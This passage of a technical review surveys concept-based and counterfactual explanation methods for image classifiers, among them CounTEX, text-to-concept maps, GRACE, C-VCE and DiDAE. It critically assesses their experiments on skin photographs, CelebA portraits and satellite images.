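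On real skin photographs, the concepts *tattoo* and *purpura/petechiae* (bleeding under the skin) both raised the probability of "malignant" in a version of the model OpenFlamingo. Most of the photographs that best matched these concepts showed purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy, rather than tattoos or bleeding. A doctor was probably already suspicious of a marked lesion, so the ink helps to predict cancer without any evidence from the lesion itself.

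At least one of the concepts mattered for dark skin whether or not the prompt included example cases with their diagnoses, but for light skin they mattered only without examples. The researchers tested this by adding four purple dots to generated pictures of healthy skin. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" in the same three situations, but not for light skin with examples. This is much stronger evidence than CCE's medical tests provide, because the test changes the picture itself and could have contradicted the explanation.

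In another version of OpenFlamingo, *neck*, *collar*, *teeth* and *hair* lowered the probability of "malignant". The best-matching photographs showed faces and scalps. As predicted, generated pictures of faces and scalps got lower probabilities than plain skin. Janizek and colleagues conclude that the model gives lower probabilities to identical lesions in these places, but their pictures contained no lesions. The experiment shows that the background affects the model's answer, but not how many real cancers on the face or scalp the model would miss.

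The researchers also used a model to distinguish normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and the concept *wiring* ranked near the top. The best-matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that the patient was already receiving care. They didn't test this concept by editing X-rays.

The ink marks were wrongly named *purpura*, which means bleeding under the skin. This is a real medical sign, so a dermatologist asked whether purpura was a sensible reason for concern might well have said yes. The researchers discovered the mistake by looking at the photographs associated with that name.

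## Concepts defined by words instead of labelled images

Most of the concept vectors described so far came from images, even when a vision-language model supplied the labels. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) introduces CounTEX, a method that uses no concept images. It produces the same kind of explanation as CCE but takes each concept's direction from a pair of sentences.

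### From two sentences to a direction

To get a direction for *stripes*, CounTEX feeds CLIP's text encoder the neutral sentence "A photo of object" and a second sentence that adds the concept, such as "A photo of striped object". It subtracts the neutral sentence's vector from the second sentence's vector and scales the difference to length one. The second sentence takes the form "A photo of object on …" for a place and "A photo of object containing …" for a part.

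The subtraction matters because CLIP's texts and images lie in separate regions of its space, even when a text describes an image. Suppose the neutral sentence lies at (1, 5), the striped one at (2, 5), and a photograph of a plain shirt at (1, 0). Adding the striped sentence's whole vector would move the photograph to (3, 5), among the texts. Adding only the difference between the sentences, (1, 0), moves it to (2, 0), where we would expect photographs of striped shirts. This works if the gap between texts and images is about the same for both sentences.

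Adding a concept requires only a sentence, so CounTEX can use large concept banks. One bank in the paper has 1,197 concepts from Broden, compared with CCE's 170.

### Into CLIP's space and back

The direction exists only in CLIP's space, so CounTEX connects that space to the classifier's with two small neural networks. The projector *P* turns the classifier's activation *z* into a CLIP vector, and the inverse projector *Q* turns a CLIP vector into an activation. Training them requires no labels. The researchers first trained them on matching pairs of vectors, which they got by running ImageNet pictures through both the classifier and CLIP. They then trained the two networks together for a few more rounds, with a penalty on the difference between *z* and *Q*(*P*(*z*)), so that converting an activation to a CLIP vector and back changes it as little as possible.

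For a given picture and target label, CounTEX computes an edited activation

*z*′ = *Q*(*P*(*z*) + Σ*w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)

where *v*ᵢ is the text direction of concept *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight. The classifier's last layer then makes a prediction from *z*′. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the sum

cross-entropy + 0.1 × (Σ|*w*ᵢ| + √(Σ*w*ᵢ²)) + 0.1 × (mean squared change in the CLIP vector)

and stops early if the prediction switches to the target. The final weights are the concept scores. For a polar bear with the target "grizzly bear", the highest scores went to *brown*, *campsite* and *monastery*, and the lowest to *white*, *snow* and *iceberg*. Most of these make sense, but *monastery* is as puzzling as the ashcan that CCE found in skin photographs.

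Unlike CCE, CounTEX doesn't first check whether a concept is present. A badly placed threshold therefore can't rule out the right explanation, as it did in CCE when a new camera made the *snow* detector detect snow on a carpet. But CounTEX can also add snow to a picture that is already snowy, because the last term of the sum limits only the size of the edit.

### The comparison with CCE

Kim, Oh and colleagues first argue that image-based vectors are unstable. For each of CCE's concepts, they drew two random sets of 30 positive and 30 negative images and fitted a vector to each. The two vectors for *stripe* had a cosine similarity of 0.73, and CCE ranked the concepts quite differently depending on which set of vectors it used. But CCE normally uses 100 images of each kind. If the random variation falls as 1/*N*, the similarity for *stripe* would be about 0.90 with that many images.

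CounTEX's rankings hardly changed when the researchers reworded the sentences, for example by replacing "containing" with "having". This is reassuring, but replacing a word with a synonym is a much smaller change than replacing every image.

Images collected to represent one concept can also contain another. Many pictures of green things contain grass, and most pictures of grass are green. In a test of what would change a classifier's prediction from Granny Smith apple to strawberry, CCE gave a large negative score to *grass*, although there was none in the picture, while CounTEX gave one to *green*.

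For a larger comparison, they used two datasets that list the attributes of each class. AwA2 has 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, and CUB has 200 bird species and 312 attributes. If the original prediction is a zebra and the target is a polar bear, attributes that only polar bears have should get high scores, and those that only zebras have should get low ones. The researchers ignored attributes that both classes have or both lack. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that an attribute of the target scores higher than an attribute of the original class.

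| Classifier | Dataset | CCE | CounTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a linear layer | AwA2 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| CLIP with a linear layer | CUB | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | AwA2 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | CUB | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50 | AwA2 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ResNet50 | CUB | 0.68 | 0.73 |

CounTEX did better in all six cases. Its highest score was for the classifier built on CLIP, which needs no projectors. The researchers used Google image search to collect the images for CCE's vectors, so better images might have narrowed the gap.

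A more serious problem is that the attribute lists describe how the animals differ, and the classifier may not use those differences to tell them apart. If a classifier recognised zebras only by their surroundings, an explanation that named stripes would still earn credit. One could probably score well without examining the classifier, by checking which attributes CLIP associates more with "zebra" than with "polar bear". CounTEX works in CLIP's space, so this could favour it over CCE. Abid and colleagues' 20 models with planted flaws are a better test in this respect, because the correct explanation is the flaw planted in the model.

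The paper does include one case of a biased model. A classifier built on CLIP misclassified a hippopotamus as a rhinoceros, and the explanation from CounTEX was to add *water* and remove *field*. In the training pictures, rhinoceroses consistently stood in fields and hippopotamuses were often in water. When the researchers used a text-guided image generator to replace the background with water, the classifier labelled the hippopotamus correctly. Changing the picture itself is a strong test, but this was done on only one picture. A control with a different background, such as a forest, would show whether water in particular made the difference.

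### Linear maps between models

CounTEX depends on two models having similar enough spaces for one to stand in for the other. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, tests this for many pairs of models with the simplest possible map. For each pair, the researchers fitted a matrix *W* and a vector *b* that minimise the average of

‖*Wz* + *b* − *u*‖²

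over ImageNet's training pictures, where *z* and *u* are the two models' activations for the same picture. In many cases the map explained more than 60% of the variation in *u*. The researchers also passed the mapped activations to the second model's own classification layer, and for many pairs this layer kept most of its accuracy. In a test with three models mapped to a fourth, about a fifth of the pictures, or pictures from a third of the classes, were enough to fit the map.

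With a map into CLIP's space, some vision models trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures could use category names alone to sort pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Most models did barely better than guessing on handwritten digits and house numbers, probably because training on ImageNet does little to teach a model to tell digits apart.

The results for colours depended heavily on the test. Most models recognised colours better than CLIP did on a test of only 11 plain patches, one per colour. On RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs with 28 labelled attributes, colours were the least reliable attributes and parts of objects the most reliable. The average AUC was 0.8. A bottleneck model that used these attribute scores classified 93.8% of the photographs correctly, compared with 94.5% for a classifier that used the true attributes. However, the tests with random concepts showed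 that high class accuracy is weak evidence that a model recognises the concepts correctly.

The researchers also tried fitting the map to ImageNet's class labels, so that each mapped activation would match the name of its class. This improved accuracy by about 5 points on tasks related to ImageNet but lowered it by about 11 points on others, such as recognising textures and shapes, because the map lost information those tasks need. Matching CLIP's whole vector, without labels, is therefore safer for concepts that have little to do with ImageNet's classes.

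Even so, the pictures used for fitting can create a false link between concepts. Suppose a classifier's layer encodes grass (1 or 0) but not stripes, and that 90% of the fitting pictures with grass show striped animals, compared with 10% of those without. The best-fitting map then predicts a *striped* value of 0.9 for grass and 0.1 for no grass, so a lawn gets 0.9 and a zebra in a bare zoo enclosure gets 0.1. The map is measuring grass, even if CLIP's direction for *striped* is perfect and nobody chose any images of stripes. An inverse map fitted to these pictures would likewise add grass when used to add stripes.

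### The way back

Measuring a concept requires only a map into CLIP's space, but a counterfactual like CounTEX's also requires a map back, which is harder. Moayeri and colleagues found that maps from CLIP to other models kept much less accuracy than maps to CLIP, which they attribute to CLIP's short vectors. A linear map from CLIP's 512 numbers to a ResNet50's 2,048 can reach only a flat 512-dimensional part of the larger space, so it loses whatever the classifier encodes elsewhere. A non-linear map such as CounTEX's can reach a curved surface instead, but it can't recover information that CLIP's vector doesn't contain.

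On new ImageNet pictures, CounTEX's inverse projector rebuilt activations with a normalised error of 0.33 for ResNet18 and 0.23 for ResNet50. By the same measure, the activations of two pictures of the same class differ by 0.71 and 0.77. The rebuilt activation is closer to the original than that of a typical picture of the same class, but the error is still large enough to affect a close decision. With only ten training pictures per class, the errors rose to 0.44 and 0.59.

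The round trip alone might change the label. If a classifier scores "rhinoceros" only slightly above "hippopotamus" and the round trip reverses their order, CounTEX could stop after adding hardly any concepts, and the small weights would not explain the change. Canizales and colleagues guard against this by explaining only pictures whose prediction stays the same when they run the erasure method without erasing any concepts. One of their erasure methods rebuilds the CLIP vector from a few concepts. With VGG19 classifiers, the rebuilding alone changed so many predictions that often no pictures were left to explain, so they stopped using this method for those networks.

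*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduces FaithTrace, which needs no map from CLIP back to the classifier. It fits a linear map from the classifier to CLIP and finds the direction in the classifier's space that most quickly increases the match with a given text. It then measures how the class score changes along that direction, which is the sensitivity *S* from the original work on concept activation vectors. For a picture of a brambling, a small finch, methods that select texts only by how well they match produced "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", while FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage".

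Yamauchi and colleagues also tested how often moving towards a method's top-ranked text lowers the score of the predicted class. Across five classifiers, this happened for 35% to 49% of the pictures with Text-To-Concept and for at most about 4% with FaithTrace. The comparison is partly circular because FaithTrace chooses texts by the quantity that the test measures. The Text-To-Concept result is more informative because it shows that a text can describe a picture well even when moving towards that text lowers the predicted class's score.

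However, FaithTrace's direction is one that detects the concept, which may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activation. In the earlier example, snow raises only the first entry of the activation and daylight raises both. If CLIP represents snow and daylight separately, a map from the classifier to CLIP must compute snow as the first entry minus the second, so FaithTrace would move along (1, −1) and remove daylight as it adds snow. A map from CLIP to the classifier instead predicts the activation from CLIP's vector and gives the correct direction for snow, (1, 0). This favours CounTEX's inverse projector despite its errors, although neither paper compares the two kinds of map.

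### Explanations for whole groups of mistakes

Canizales and colleagues list the smallest sets of concepts that matter for each picture, and they also tested whether these explanations hold for more than one picture. They used RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images sorted into ten kinds of land use. They discuss four groups of pictures in detail, such as the trucks that a ResNet18 failed to recognise. For each group, there was at least one erasure method with which five or fewer explanations covered every picture. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more pictures than longer ones.

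This is a useful way to summarise a type of mistake, but there are many explanations to choose from. For lakes that a VGG19 mistook for pasture, one version of the method found an average of more than 10,000 sets of concepts per picture, each enough to preserve the prediction. Groups of mistakes typically had fewer than 100 pictures, so it isn't surprising that a few well-chosen sets could cover them all. Splitting a group at random gives better evidence, since the most common explanations were largely the same in both halves in most cases.

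### Unfamiliar classes and satellite images

A fitted text method can carry over to new classes if CLIP already represents them. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) presents GRACE, which rewrites a CLIP image vector as a weighted mixture of named concepts. GRACE compares the image with every concept in a large vocabulary, uses a small trained network to suppress irrelevant matches, and rebuilds the image vector from the text vectors of the rest. Training mainly preserves how similar the images are to one another and doesn't require an exact copy of each vector.

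The researchers split ImageNet's classes into training and test classes in five ways, each time with as little overlap in concepts as possible. GRACE did almost as well on the test classes as a version trained on all classes, so the trained part of the method doesn't need examples of each concept beforehand. But CLIP, the vocabulary and the general style of the photographs stayed the same.

The losses were larger on other datasets. The table shows how accurately CLIP's original vectors and the rebuilt ones matched pictures with class names. EXPLAIN-R is an older method that finds concepts through automatically written captions. Both methods were trained only on ImageNet.

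| Vectors | ImageNet | Food101 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 62% | 81% | 63% |
| GRACE | 48% | 63% | 32% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 51% | 46% | 16% |

GRACE kept about three quarters of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and food but only half on flowers. CLIP recognised the flowers about as well as ImageNet's classes, so the loss must come from the decomposition. One likely cause is the vocabulary, which came from captions of ImageNet pictures. When the researchers replaced it with one from general web captions, accuracy on flowers fell further to 25%, while accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

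The named concepts can also reflect things associated with an image's subject rather than what the image shows. GRACE's strongest concept for rickshaws was *tokyo*, volcanoes activated *chile* and *indonesia*, and oscilloscopes activated *casio g*, apparently a reference to the watches. Peirone and colleagues treat such cases as signs of bias and don't claim that the concepts cause a model's predictions.

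Satellite images are a harder test because they look unlike most captioned pictures on the web. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that name individual neurons and introduced its own, SIEVE. SIEVE collects the images that activate a neuron most, uses CLIP to propose names for what those images share, and uses an image generator to make pictures of each name. A name passes if enough of the generated images activate the neuron as strongly as the top 1% of real images do. The table shows the average share of generated images that met that threshold, for a ResNet18 trained on ordinary scenes (Places365) and another trained on satellite images (EuroSAT).

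| Method | Ordinary scenes | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 57% | 43% |
| WWW | 47% | 37% |
| SIEVE | 84% | 75% |

All three methods did worse on satellite images, which may be because the names were worse, the test was worse, or both. The generated pictures used in the test looked little like real aerial views, so a neuron correctly named "river" might not respond to a drawing of a river seen from the bank. SIEVE leads the other two methods partly because it discards names with below-average results and then recalculates the average.

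Canizales and colleagues found stranger concepts on EuroSAT. When CLIP itself was the classifier, the five most widely applicable explanations for correctly recognised fields of annual crops included *fairy* and *coal*. Those for seas and lakes that CLIP mistook for forest included the combination of *smoke*, *rat* and *duck*. The researchers suspect that VGG19 had the least plausible explanations because of poor maps to CLIP's space. CLIP needs no such map, so its odd explanations must come from its text directions, the 150 available concepts or its own way of classifying fields.

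### Preparing a text-based explanation for a new domain

The maps are easier to adapt to a new domain than image-based detectors, because they need only unlabelled images. An analyst with a satellite classifier can run satellite images through the classifier and CLIP and fit the maps on those images instead of ImageNet. She then needs to test the maps by sending new satellite images through both, without adding any concepts, and counting how often the classifier's prediction changes. If it changes often, the counterfactuals aren't trustworthy, however sensible they sound.

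This check doesn't test whether CLIP matches the words to the right images. A map can reproduce CLIP's vectors perfectly even if CLIP mislabels ploughed fields as coal, and such mistakes tend to be systematic. Finding them requires some labelled pictures from the new domain, as it does with image-based detectors.

Text concepts can also help describe how a domain has changed. Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes on which ImageNet models often fail. As expected, the readings for *indoors* were clearly higher on ObjectNet. An analyst could monitor many concepts and investigate those whose readings change most. But a new camera can also shift a reading, so she should look at some of the pictures before concluding that their content has changed.

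## Counterfactuals that produce a changed image

CCE keeps each concept within the range seen in its example images, but several permitted changes can still add up to an activation that no photograph would produce. If a method turns the edit into a picture, people can check whether it looks real, and the whole classifier can process it, not just its last layers. Maksudov and colleagues did this for chest X-rays with an autoencoder, which lost small details. Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which produce much sharper pictures.

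### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes each picture with random noise,

√*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

and the network learns to predict the noise. The number *a* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over many steps. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. To edit an existing picture, it adds a moderate amount of noise, enough to hide whether a mouth is smiling but not enough to hide the face. It then removes the noise while steering towards the desired output.

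Earlier methods used a classifier to steer image generation. At every step, the classifier's gradient shows which change to the noisy picture would make "smiling" more probable, and the program adjusts the predicted noise to match. But most classifiers were trained only on clean pictures. According to *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), steering with an ordinary classifier produces tiny changes that resemble adversarial perturbations. Developers can train another classifier on noisy pictures, but the resulting counterfactual explains that classifier instead of the one people use.

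The same paper introduces a compromise, DVCE, which takes the gradient of a helper classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations and adjusts it to lie within a set angle of the original classifier's gradient. The pictures look much better, but it is less clear which classifier they explain. In a test in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), with 100 pictures and 100 steps, the two gradients were more than 60 degrees apart in 97.73% of cases. If the permitted angle is 60 degrees, the adjusted gradient in those cases has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the original classifier's gradient, and the rest comes from the helper. In a test in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) with a random classifier, whose gradients are meaningless, the helper still produced meaningful edits. A convincing picture from DVCE is therefore weak evidence about the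 original classifier.

### A concept layer inside the generator

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) builds the concepts into the diffusion model so that the model can guide its own image generation. The method, C-VCE, uses a U-Net, the usual type of network for predicting noise. A U-Net compresses the noisy image into a short summary and then expands it into a noise prediction, while side connections carry fine detail past the narrow middle.

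The concept layer is in this narrow middle. A small classifier there estimates the probability of each concept, such as *smiling* or *young*, and another component combines these probabilities with the summary before the network expands it. The network learns to predict the noise and to recognise the labelled concepts at the same time, so the concept classifier learns from noisy pictures from the start.

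To switch a concept on or off, the user replaces its estimated probability with 1 or 0. At each step, the program predicts the noise once with the user's values and once with the network's own estimates, then exaggerates the difference:

(1 + *w*) × prediction with the user's values − *w* × prediction with the network's estimates

Suppose the two predictions for one entry are 0.5 and 0.4. With *w* = 3, the program uses 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8, which makes the difference four times as large.

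C-VCE is also meant to change only the relevant part of the picture. At each step, the program estimates the clean picture and calculates which parts of it most affect the concept's probability. It uses the exaggerated prediction in those parts and, everywhere else, the exact noise that leads back to the original picture. A diagram in the paper shows an external classifier supplying the gradient used to find the relevant parts, so C-VCE may still need such a classifier, though the classifier would only have to process estimates of clean pictures.

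Oueslati and colleagues tested the method only on CelebA's celebrity portraits and compared it only with L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed pictures. The table shows the results for adding a smile.

| Measure | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| External classifier detects the new attribute | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Average pixel change | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |
| Same person, according to a face-recognition network | 95.1% | 94.5% |
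| Face detector finds no face | 3.84% | 2.44% |
| Unrealistic appearance (sFID, lower is better) | 11.65 | 11.42 |

C-VCE changed the pictures less than the baseline did and ruined fewer of them, but it was slightly less successful at adding the smile. According to the paper's summary, however, C-VCE matches or improves on the baseline. The pixel change is smaller partly because C-VCE restores everything outside the selected region. An experiment without this step would show how much the concept layer contributes.

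The test also provides little evidence about explanation. The user adds a smile and an external classifier checks for one, so the result shows only that the classifier recognizes the added smile. CCE is used for a harder task, finding which concept would correct a mistake about something else. One could use C-VCE's images for this by switching concepts one at a time and running a separate classifier on each result, but the experiments don't include such a test.

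### Women with beards

Oueslati and colleagues also tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE succeeded for 75% of the pictures and C-VCE for 1.3%. They consider C-VCE's low rate a strength, because the method respects the correlations in the data and avoids implausible pictures. C-VCE still changed the pictures by an average of 0.0182 per pixel, more than it changed them to add a smile.

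This behaviour is a serious drawback for finding shortcuts. A beard classifier may have learned to recognise men instead, and the obvious test is to show it women with beards and men without them. Likewise, if every dog in the training data stood in snow, C-VCE might be unable to produce a dog on a carpet, the picture a developer would need most. L-DVCE's bearded women looked artificial, so they are not ideal test pictures, but they do contain the right combination of features.

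### Making a face older

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal model of how concepts influence one another to decide which other concepts should change. The framework combines this model with the classifier and a generator that redraws a picture to match a list of concepts. In the main example, the classifier sorts CelebA portraits into young and old, and the generator is StarGAN, an older type of image network rather than a diffusion model. In the causal model, age affects grey hair and glasses, so making a person "not young" also makes both more likely.

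They measure a concept's effect by its probability of sufficiency. For a portrait that the classifier calls "young", this is

P(the classifier would answer "old" if *young* were switched off | this portrait)

One portrait shows a woman with neither grey hair nor glasses. The generator produced four older versions of her:

| Grey hair | Glasses | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Young |
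| Yes | No | Old |
| No | Yes | Old |
| Yes | Yes | Old |

The probability of sufficiency is therefore the chance that she would have grey hair, glasses or both if she were old. Under the causal model, this probability is 0.121. If we assume instead that the concepts are independent, making her old doesn't change her hair or glasses, so the probability is 0.

The paper's appendix shows how the causal model handles grey hair. It divides people into hidden types. In the model, 77.4% would never have grey hair, 15.1% would have it only as old men, 7.1% would have it whenever they are old, 0.3% would have it if they are male or old, and 0.1% always have it. The woman can't belong to the last type, because her hair isn't grey. Her chance of grey hair in old age is therefore (0.071 + 0.003) / 0.999 ≈ 0.074. The rest of the 0.121 must come from glasses, which implies a chance of about 0.05 if the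 two are otherwise independent:

1 − (1 − 0.074) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.12

Across all portraits of young people that the classifier classifies as "young", switching off *young* changes the prediction with probability 0.972 if grey hair and glasses change as a result, and 0.966 if they don't. The difference is larger for makeup in a second classifier, which predicts CelebA's "attractive" label. In that causal model, makeup can make a nose look more pointed and eyebrows more arched. For young women without makeup whom the classifier classifies as unattractive, adding makeup changes the prediction with probability 0.410 if these features change as a result, and 0.353 if they don't.

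Changing a single concept can also show what a classifier relies on. Adding only grey hair changed the classification from "young" to "old" for 58% of men but 18% of women. Bjøru and colleagues warn that the generated grey hair looked comparatively poor, so the classifier may have responded partly to image quality.

They also compared their results with Kim and colleagues' TCAV scores. For arched eyebrows, the TCAV score was 0.995 among women classified as unattractive, although adding arched eyebrows changed the answer for only 3.4% of them. Both can be true because TCAV counts even a minute increase in the classifier's score. It is more puzzling that removing arched eyebrows made the classifier answer "attractive" more often than adding them did (8.5% versus 3.4% for women, and 21.4% versus 0.3% for men). The researchers suggest that the TCAV vector had picked up other concepts that tend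 to occur with arched eyebrows.

### Should other concepts stay fixed?

Bjøru and colleagues argue that other concepts should change in response to the edited one, because the effect with everything else held fixed depends on the list of concepts. If *young* is the only concept on the list, the generator can add grey hair and wrinkles, and the result includes the whole effect of age. If the list also contains *grey hair* and *glasses*, holding them fixed removes part of that effect. If it contains every visible sign of age, changing *young* leaves the image unchanged. The total effect, which includes changes in the other concepts, is the same in all three cases.

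However, the total effect can hide a flaw in the classifier. The value of 0 for the woman's portrait shows that the classifier does not respond to her older face unless she also has grey hair or glasses. The value of 0.121 measures how likely the classifier would have been to call her old if she had been old. Holding the other concepts fixed suits a developer who is looking for shortcuts, while letting them change in response suits someone who wants to know how a real change would affect a person. Reporting both values would avoid confusion.

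Even when other concepts are allowed to follow the changed one, not everything correlated with it should change. In *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026), the rule is to set the chosen concept, update only the concepts it influences, and leave all others as they were. For example, ageing can turn hair grey, but dyeing hair grey doesn't make a person old. By the same rule, adding a beard must not change a person's gender, so the correct counterfactual for a woman is a bearded woman, however rare bearded women are in the data. Holding all other concepts fixed gives the same result, so neither approach justifies C-VCE's missing beards.

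A causal model also brings a new source of error, because different models can fit the same data and lead to opposite explanations. Suppose half of young people and half of old people wear glasses. In one model, age has no effect on glasses. In another, people with glasses stop wearing them as they age, and people without glasses start. Both models match the data perfectly. But under the first model, a young person without glasses would certainly not wear them in old age, while under the second she certainly would.

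Bjøru and colleagues therefore also calculate the range of answers from all causal models that have the same arrows between concepts and fit the data. For the woman's portrait, the range is 0.121 to 0.138, so the choice among these models matters little. The range does not account for errors in the arrows themselves. The researchers took the arrows partly from correlations in CelebA, used a language model to decide their directions, and required age and gender to be independent although they are correlated in the data.

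### Fast edits along borrowed directions

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoder), a method that edits one concept at a time without changing the others. It builds on foundation models, large pretrained networks such as CLIP that developers adapt to many tasks.

The procedure has four steps:

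1. The foundation model, whose weights stay fixed, turns the picture into a vector.
2. A diffusion model works out the noise from which it can rebuild the picture, given this vector. The noise retains details that the vector leaves out, such as pose and layout.
3. The program moves the vector along one direction from a dictionary, until the reading for that direction reaches the highest or lowest value seen in a set of real pictures.
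4. The diffusion model rebuilds the picture from the same noise and the changed vector.

The dictionary can come from labelled concepts, from the directions in which the vectors vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few of many possible directions. To explain a classifier, the program first approximates it with a linear function of the foundation model's vector, then uses that function to determine whether to raise or lower each reading.

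*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes an earlier version that reversed the sign of a reading or calculated the step from the classifier's boundary, which could take the vector outside the range of real pictures. The new limit keeps each reading within that range but, like CCE's limits, does not ensure that the vector as a whole stays within it.

DiDAE is fast because it calculates each edit directly, while most competing methods search for one with hundreds of gradient steps. Bender and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets with known shortcuts. In Square, the classifier should judge the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness nearly always predicted the answer during training. In CelebA, gender predicted whether a person was blond, and in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the hospital predicted whether there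 was a tumour.

Each method's counterfactuals were used to repair the classifier. If a counterfactual changes only the shortcut, for example by turning a blond woman into a blond man, it is added to the training data with its original label, "blond". The gain is the percentage of the classifier's error on balanced test pictures that the repair removes. For example, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% halves the error, which is a gain of 50.

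| Dataset | Gain, DiDAE | Gain, SCE | Gain, FastDiME | Pictures per second, DiDAE | SCE | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 77.0 | 90.6 | 66.3 | 47.8 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| CelebA | 35.5 | 23.4 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 35.0 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

DiDAE was more than 2,000 times as fast as SCE on Square, but about 17 times as fast on tissue images, where FastDiME was slightly faster than DiDAE. These speeds exclude the time to train the diffusion model. DiDAE had the largest gain on the two sets of real images, though its result on tissue images varied considerably between runs. SCE had only one run on each of these two datasets.

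The repairs also relied on a classifier trained without the shortcut to identify the counterfactuals that had changed only the shortcut. Developers rarely have such a classifier. When people instead labelled each direction once, the gain stayed about the same on Square but fell from 32.7 to 20.9 on CelebA in a single run.

Changing the images worked much better than removing the shortcut's direction from the vectors. For a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors, the gain on CelebA was 70.6 with changed images and 22.6 with the direction removed. Bender and colleagues think that foundation models store a concept in several directions at once, so traces remain after one is removed. The CT network Pillar-0 also seems to store concepts this way.

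### Water jets and railway tracks

DiDAE can also search a large dictionary for shortcuts that nobody has named in advance. Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's space, without changes, to examine classifiers built on a different foundation model, DINOv3. The program selects directions that help predict the classifier's score and looks for edits that should change its prediction. It then generates the edited images and runs the real classifier on them. An edit counts only if the prediction changes and the intended CLIP score moves in the right direction.

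In one test, the researchers planted a shortcut by training a classifier only on fireboats with water jets and lifeboats without them. The water jet ranked first. Of 444 edits that should have changed the classifier's answer, 109 did so after being rendered as images, and 92 of those also passed the CLIP check. For a direction named *hertfordshire*, only 4 of 309 passed.

These numbers show how unreliable an edit can be if nobody turns it into an image. However, the first count uses the linear approximation of the classifier, so some edits may have failed because the approximation was poor.

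The other test used a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The ranking revealed *graffiti*, a known shortcut, and *tracks*, a new one. Adding counterfactuals for *tracks* to the training data raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the original classifier had misclassified only 2 of the 45 test pictures with tracks.

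The pictures also showed that *tracks* was a misleading name. The direction represented a view straight down the rails, often without any car, and the edits often changed the whole scene. DiDAE's check can confirm that a reading changed, but not that the reading measures what its name suggests.

### What has to work in a new domain

A method that produces images depends on more parts than CCE, and each part can fail on new data. The table shows where the parts came from in the three sets of experiments.

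| Method | Generator | Concepts | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-VCE | Trained and tested on CelebA | Trained and tested on CelebA | None |
| Bjøru and colleagues | Trained and tested on CelebA | CelebA's labels | Mostly learned from CelebA |
| DiDAE | Usually trained for each domain | Public dictionary reused for several classifiers | None |

Only DiDAE's experiments test any form of transfer. The public dictionary worked for classifiers it wasn't made for, including those built on DINOv3. Bender and colleagues also used it on NICO++, a collection of animals in varied surroundings, where the resulting repair raised a classifier's accuracy from 57% to 64%. But they didn't measure how often the dictionary's named directions were right on new kinds of images. The Camelyon17 experiment involves several hospitals, but it tests whether DiDAE can reveal a classifier's reliance on the hospital,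 not whether concepts learned at one hospital work at another.

The generator is harder to reuse. For the tissue images, the researchers took a diffusion model pretrained on such images and trained it further on Camelyon17, because a model trained from scratch on a thousand images was not good enough. Oueslati and colleagues suggest that C-VCE could be useful in medicine, but they have tested it only on faces. Its tendency to suppress rare combinations would be a particular concern in medicine, since the diagnoses that most need checking may be those of patients with unusual combinations of findings.

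An analyst can partly test a generator by running new pictures through it without changing any concept and checking whether the classifier's answer changes, as she would when testing the maps to CLIP's space. StarGAN can fail this test even on CelebA, because it treats age as either young or old. It may make a nearly old person look younger while adding glasses, and the glasses then seem to have changed the answer. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) describes related tests, such as whether the picture shows the requested change and how well it preserves the person's identity.

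Using the same data for the classifier and the generator also has a disadvantage. Bjøru and colleagues point out that if two features always occur together and only one is on the list of concepts, the generator may change both while the change is attributed only to the listed concept. The counterfactual would then hide a shortcut that the classifier learned from the same data. Training the generator on more varied images could expose the shortcut, provided the generator also works well on the classifier's own images.

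A causal model needs its own check, because it can become wrong even if the pictures stay perfect. CelebA contains few people with grey hair, which is why the model gives the woman only a 7.4% chance of having it in old age. Suppose the true chance in another population is 50%, while the chance of glasses stays at 5%. With the same classifier and the same four pictures, the probability of sufficiency would be

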